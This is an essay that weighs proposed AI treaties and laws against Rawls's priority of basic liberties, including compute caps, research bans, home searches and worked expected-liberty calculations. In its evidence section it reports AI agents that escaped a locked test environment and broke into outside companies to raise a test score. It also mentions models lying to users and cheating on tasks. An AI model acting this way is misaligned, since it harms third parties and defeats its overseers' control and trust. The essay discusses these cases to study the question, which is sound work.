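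The treaty's caps are low enough to affect universities. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice. A university group using the 16 chips it may keep in an unmonitored building would pass 10²² operations in about a week, so a graduate student would need official approval for an eight-day experiment. She might object that experiments are part of how a scientist thinks. She has a stronger claim to freedom of thought than a company does, but biologists also need approval for some experiments, and few people think this abolishes freedom of thought. The approval process would threaten that freedom if officials approved experiments by the government's supporters and refused those by its critics. A limit that depends only on the number of operations leaves officials less room to do this.

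Some of the proposals would give citizens more freedom, or at least make their freedom more useful. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers publish regular reports on the risks of their models, in addition to the test results and safety plans that California and New York already require. A failed Utah bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Companies may dislike having to publish this information, but citizens need it to judge whether their AI laws are just.

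### Research and publication

Scher and colleagues describe their research bans as narrow. The bans cover two kinds of result that have very different claims to protection.

Suppose Dana discovers how to train a powerful model with a tenth of the usual computation. Her method is a set of building instructions, which probably fall outside the central range of free speech, so a law could keep it secret. There is a precedent in American law, which treats information on the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it. Emil discovers that inspectors cannot detect a forbidden training run if it is disguised in a simple way. The treaty would ban his work because it endangers verification. But citizens accepted restrictions for the sake of the treaty, and they need to know whether it works. If a rival state already uses Emil's method and his work is kept secret, they will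 go on trusting a treaty that has failed.

A milder rule that required Emil to tell the inspectors first and allowed him to publish after a fixed number of months would work almost as well. Security researchers do much the same when they find flaws in software. If the milder rule worked equally well, the outright ban would be unreasonable by Rawls's standard for regulations. But some flaws might be impossible to repair, and then the government would have to show that the danger justified delaying publication for longer.

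Banning research goes further than banning its publication. The researchers would lose their occupation, but most could do other scientific work, and Rawls listed free choice of occupation among the primary goods separately from the basic liberties. The larger difficulty is enforcement. Research on algorithms is harder to detect than a stock of chips because it can be done with pencil and paper. Scher and colleagues suggest methods such as interviews and reports from whistleblowers. If these weren't enough, a government determined to enforce the ban would have to read what scientists write to one another, which would take more liberty from them than the ban itself.

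### Searches of private computers

The draft treaty relies on police and intelligence agencies to find the world's AI chips. They would trace sales, require owners to report what they have, watch for unusual use of electricity and demand inspections of suspicious sites. Inspecting a building that holds thousands of chips is like inspecting a chemical plant, but searching a home is different because Rawls's list protects people from arbitrary arrest and seizure. Since the list rules out only arbitrary seizure, it leaves room for a search that a judge has approved based on evidence about that particular home.

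The searches would have to go further as the technology improves. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with the same amount of computation become more capable every year, because algorithms and data improve. If the computation needed for a dangerous system fell by two-thirds each year, a rate invented for illustration, then giving the same protection would require lowering the limit from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² in a little over four years and to 10²¹ in a little over six. At the speed assumed above, a single chip can perform 10²¹ operations in twelve days, so inspectors would have to search offices and homes as well as warehouses.

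The only way to avoid this is to stop the research that brings the number down. So the coalition would have to choose between a stricter ban on research and wider searches, each of which restricts a basic liberty. A cap on chips that raises no question under Rawls's rule in its first year may depend by its sixth year on measures that do. Its supporters should have to justify those measures at the start. This is also an argument for acting early, since the paper predicts that chips will spread and verification will become harder the longer governments wait.

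### Who would hold the power

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The proposal limits the number of governments that must agree to a change so that the council can respond quickly. A woman in Kenya would live under limits set by two governments that she cannot vote out. Rawls permits this unequal liberty only if she could accept it because it makes her own freedom more secure. She might well accept it, since a few foreign companies already make decisions that could kill her, and she can't vote them out either. But her acceptance would depend on the council using its power only to control AI.

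Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the present course creates more. Shue argues that people who give up political participation for safety end up without a guarantee of safety, and his argument applies to any council that citizens cannot remove or overrule. An American voter would also share control with the Chinese government, which its own citizens can't remove.

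Amodei's proposals raise the same question inside one country. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI systems with human interests but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, quotes his view that a regulator would be the single point of failure. Le Pogam is right that the officials need checks. Amodei does propose some limits on federal control. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants courts to keep holding companies liable for harm. But these provisions mainly stop companies from escaping control. They do little for a company or researcher treated unfairly by the agency, who would need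 a right to appeal to a court.

Leaving the power to stop AI development with companies is no safer for liberty. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, advised everyone to slow down. Citizens can replace a government that misuses this power, but they can't replace the head of a company. In The Decoder's reading (*Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*), Amodei's June 2026 essay presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of AI tyranny, two roles Rawls would have recognised.

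### How far the evidence goes

A limit on chips needs only ordinary evidence of danger, but a government must meet a higher standard to ban publications or search homes. Rawls's public-order test would rule out nearly all such measures against a merely possible disaster. Even on the looser reading that suits an irreversible disaster, the government must establish as many of the steps leading to it as it can, by methods its opponents also accept. If the disaster is an AI system escaping control and killing everyone, the steps are roughly that AI systems pursue ends their makers did not intend, that the makers cannot reliably prevent this, that later systems become too capable for people to stop, and that such a system would kill or permanently subdue humanity.

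Recent experience shows that AI systems pursue unintended ends. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, which are systems that act on a computer without a person directing each step, had escaped from a locked testing environment. They reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei reports that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is the kind of common experience that Rawls wanted, because a person can accept it without a theory of machine goals.

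There is also good evidence that developers cannot yet prevent such behaviour reliably. They don't write a model's goals into it directly. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, and Scher and colleagues explain that engineers can't tell from these numbers why a model made a particular choice. They also cite tests in which people easily got models to produce what the developers had tried to prevent, and in which models lied to users or found ways to cheat on their tasks. Other researchers can repeat these tests. This evidence doesn't settle whether the problem will remain unsolved. Amodei thinks that careful companies can make the risks "very small", though never zero.

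The evidence is much weaker for systems that don't exist. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anyone can at least check that forecast by the autumn of 2027. But even if it comes true, societies could recover from the disaster.

The case that AI could cause extinction rests on argument. Scher and colleagues reason that a superintelligent system might kill people to stop them from building rivals to it, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. They do not fully defend their view that developers are failing to solve the problem in time, because their subject is the treaty. They also report a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely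 bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, while most put the chance lower. Amodei has put the chance of something going wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. These figures are the judgments of informed people, but they aren't based on a record of past cases, so a citizen who doubts them isn't ignoring an established method.

The best objection to a drastic restriction draws on the July incident. The agents broke into other companies because a test rewarded a high score and their containment was weak, and nobody was hurt. A sceptic can say that companies should design better tests and contain agents more securely, as engineers do after other accidents, and that nothing in the incident suggests a wish to harm humanity. Someone who fears extinction can reply that OpenAI did not intend the break-ins and had tried to contain the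 agents, and that a much more capable system with the same faults could cause a catastrophe without wishing to harm anyone. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he thinks the standards Anthropic holds up as the best in the industry are "woefully inadequate". The two sides disagree about how far to extrapolate from the incident.

Critics also point out that the people who warn about AI often sell it. Sacks calls Anthropic's proposals an attempt to capture the regulators. A commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Many signers of the 2025 Statement have no AI company to protect. It is also hard to explain as advertising a company's admission that its own software attacked other firms.

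The strength of the evidence depends on the catastrophe. Some rulers clearly want to keep power for life, and AI could watch and censor a population at much lower cost than human informers do, so the argument that AI could bring permanent tyranny has fewer disputed steps than the argument that it could cause extinction. The evidence is weaker for a war that machines start by mistake. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could trigger or prolong a war, though he wants governments to develop them before they pay "a terrible price".

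Reasonable people can therefore agree that AI agents have escaped their makers' control, that companies under competitive pressure may not take enough care, and that some governments will misuse any power they acquire. They can't be expected to agree on the probability of extinction, or on whether a halt lasting decades would do more good than harm. The agreed facts are enough to justify outside testing, public reports of accidents and limits on very large training runs. They probably also justify keeping a few results like Dana's secret for a short period, if a court can review the secrecy. The case for banning whole fields of research, or for general searches of private computers, depends on the disputed estimates, and a citizen who rejects those estimates could reasonably refuse to give up a basic liberty.

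The 2025 Statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to wait until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. Governments treat new medicines in a similar way, and Rawls's rule does not forbid this, since building superintelligence is not a basic liberty. But for speech and conscience, Rawls put the burden on the government. A law that banned papers about AI until scientists agreed that publishing them was safe would reverse this. The 64 percent support in the organisers' polling would not justify it, because the priority of liberty protects people against majorities too.

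Scher and colleagues observe that societies already take strict measures, for example in the nuclear industry, against dangers hundreds of times less likely than a 10 percent risk of extinction. Their argument strongly supports strict control of AI companies, but the measures they have in mind mostly restrict the people who run the machinery. It does not follow that a 10 percent estimate justifies restricting what everyone else may say.

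### A restriction worked out in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the form of the calculation. Suppose a citizen's liberties are worth 100 points in total. Without a restriction, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys them all. A restriction removes 2 points and cuts the chance to 5 percent. Her expected total is 0.90 × 100 = 90 points without the restriction and 0.95 × 98 = 93.1 with it, so the restriction seems worth having.

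Now suppose that the restriction may become permanent and grow until it leaves her only 40 points. Let *q* be the chance of this if no catastrophe happens first. Her expected total is then

0.95 × [98 × (1 − *q*) + 40 × *q*] = 93.1 − 55.1*q*.

This equals 90 when *q* is about 0.056. If the chance that the restriction becomes permanent is above 5.6 percent, it takes away more liberty than it saves. At 10 percent, the expected total is 87.6.

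Rawls would have rejected both the sum that favours the restriction and the one that condemns it, because both assume that liberties can be added up. The 40 points might stand for a country with free worship but no elections, or for one with elections but no free worship, and as Hart argued, citizens will disagree about how many points each liberty is worth. The method also aims at the largest expected amount of liberty, an aim Rawls gave up in 1982, and it discounts a grave loss by its improbability, as the Supreme Court did in *Dennis*, which he criticised.

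Scoring by points also favours the long series of small restrictions that Rawls's revision guards against. Suppose a further law takes away 2 more points and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 2 percent. The total rises to 0.98 × 96 = 94.1. A third law that takes away 1 point and cuts the chance to 0.5 percent raises the total to 94.5.

The calculation comes closer to Rawls's later view if it instead uses each citizen's chance of ending up with a fully adequate scheme of liberties. Suppose the scheme with the small restriction is still adequate and the scheme that leaves 40 points is not. A citizen's chance is 90 percent without the restriction and 95 percent with it. If there is a 10 percent chance that the restriction becomes permanent, her chance with it falls to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent, so she would do better without it. The gain disappears once the chance of permanence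 reaches about 5.3 percent. This is close to the earlier figure, but the method doesn't require anyone to decide how many points an election is worth.

This version treats all inadequate schemes as equally bad, so a permanent regime that bans opposition parties but allows private life and religion counts the same as everyone dying. Most people would much rather live under the regime, and their descendants might one day overthrow it.

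It also gives one figure for every citizen, although the burdens fall unequally. If the restriction lets officials read AI researchers' letters, the shopkeeper may have an adequate scheme of liberties while the researcher does not, even when everything goes as planned. The shopkeeper's chance of having an adequate scheme is then 95 percent, while the researcher's may be close to zero. An average over all citizens cannot show that the researcher would accept the restriction.

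Under the calculation, any increase in the scheme's chance of lasting is also a reason to act, whereas Rawls asked only for a scheme that is adequate and likely to last. This difference matters little at 90 percent, since few people would call a scheme secure if it had a one in ten chance of vanishing. But if the restriction raised the chance from 99.98 to 99.99 percent, Rawls would probably have seen no case for it.

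### Permanent tyranny on both sides

The example so far compares a catastrophe with an overgrown restriction. But permanent tyranny can come about with or without restrictions. A company that controls very capable systems might seize power if nobody restrains it, and a government might do so with the powers it acquired to restrain the company. Supporters of restrictions tend to worry about the company and opponents about the government. A fair comparison has to count both risks, as the following table does, again with invented figures.

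| Outcome | No restriction | Inspection of large data centres | Searches of all private computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Permanent tyranny by a company, an AI system or a government, using AI | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Permanent tyranny through the new powers | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| A fully adequate scheme survives | 90% | 94% | 88% |

General searches do most to prevent extinction, but they leave citizens worse off than no restriction would. Inspecting data centres is better than either, because it removes much of the danger and gives officials few powers over ordinary people. The figures illustrate what someone has to claim to defend a restriction, and are not evidence of the real chances. Scher and colleagues say that their treaty carries less authoritarian risk than the present course, which implies that the two rows for tyranny would add up to less with the treaty than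 without it. That may be true, since a halt would also stop governments from building more powerful tools for surveillance. It is more plausible for the limits on chips than for the ban on research.

A citizen who thinks living under tyranny is much better than dying could give the rows different weights. Rawls's rule does not allow this, because both outcomes end the use of the two moral powers. She might accept the searches because they lower the chance of extinction by a further percentage point, but she would then be valuing survival for its own sake, which the rule does not count.

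### How a temporary restriction becomes permanent

The longer a temporary restriction lasts, the greater the chance that it becomes permanent. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5 percent chance that the restriction becomes permanent and grows into one that no longer leaves an adequate scheme. After ten years the chance is about 4.9 percent, just below the level that would cancel the gain in the example. After thirty years it is about 14 percent, and the citizen's chance of keeping an adequate scheme has fallen to about 82 percent. If good safeguards reduce the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, she has a 92 percent chance after thirty years, which is still better than the 90 percent she started with. A treaty that may last for decades therefore needs much stronger safeguards than a law that will end in two years.

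Restrictions meant to prevent a catastrophe are especially likely to last, because no catastrophe happens whether a ban works or the danger was never real. Officials can always say that the ban succeeded, and critics cannot point to a failure. If the ban covers research on AI itself, it may also slow the work that would make it unnecessary. Amodei thinks that researchers can learn a great deal about safety from present models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A halt would probably end sooner if it let researchers keep studying those models.

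The proposals differ in how they would end. The ban in the 2025 Statement has two conditions for ending but no end date, and the signatories did not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. Scher and colleagues tie the end of their halt to progress on safety, which nobody can predict. Amodei's waiting period lasts two or three months for each model, but an agency could extend it, so the law would have to specify for how long and on what grounds. The Casar and Sanders ban would be formally permanent, but it might be easier to undo than a temporary treaty, because a later Congress could repeal it after an open debate, while American voters alone could not change an international council's decisions.

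A legislature can lower the risk by making restrictions on basic liberties expire unless it renews them. For example, every two years the government would have to publish its evidence and a majority would have to vote for the ban again. In the meantime, courts would hear complaints, and an independent body would report how often officials had used their powers and against whom. Like Rawls, these rules place the burden of justification on those who want to keep the restriction.

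If a ban has an expiry date and the vote to renew it fails for some unrelated reason, dangerous results could become public within days, and nobody can recall a paper once people have copied it. A supporter might say that doubts should be settled in favour of the ban, because a government can lift an unnecessary ban next year. This is persuasive as long as the government really can and will lift it, which is in doubt. A short extension when a vote fails would deal with accidents without making the ban permanent.

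Preparing early may help too. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for developing the tools for a slowdown before anyone needs them. Preparation carries a risk, because a bad government could also use equipment that can monitor every large computer. But legislators who prepare before a disaster can debate who may use the equipment, and for what, more carefully than legislators who write the rules in the week after one.

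Evidence that restrictions become entrenched deserves the same scrutiny as evidence about AI. Many emergency laws have outlived their emergencies. American prosecutors were still using the Espionage Act a century after it passed, but the United States also still had elections and a free press. This record makes it likely that some restriction will outlast its purpose, but much less likely that it will destroy the whole scheme of liberties. Neither permanent global tyranny nor human extinction has ever happened, so an opponent of restrictions who dismisses estimates of extinction as guesswork can't rely on an equally speculative estimate of global tyranny. The danger that restrictions will outlast their purpose is well documented, and it is reason enough to insist on expiry dates and court review.
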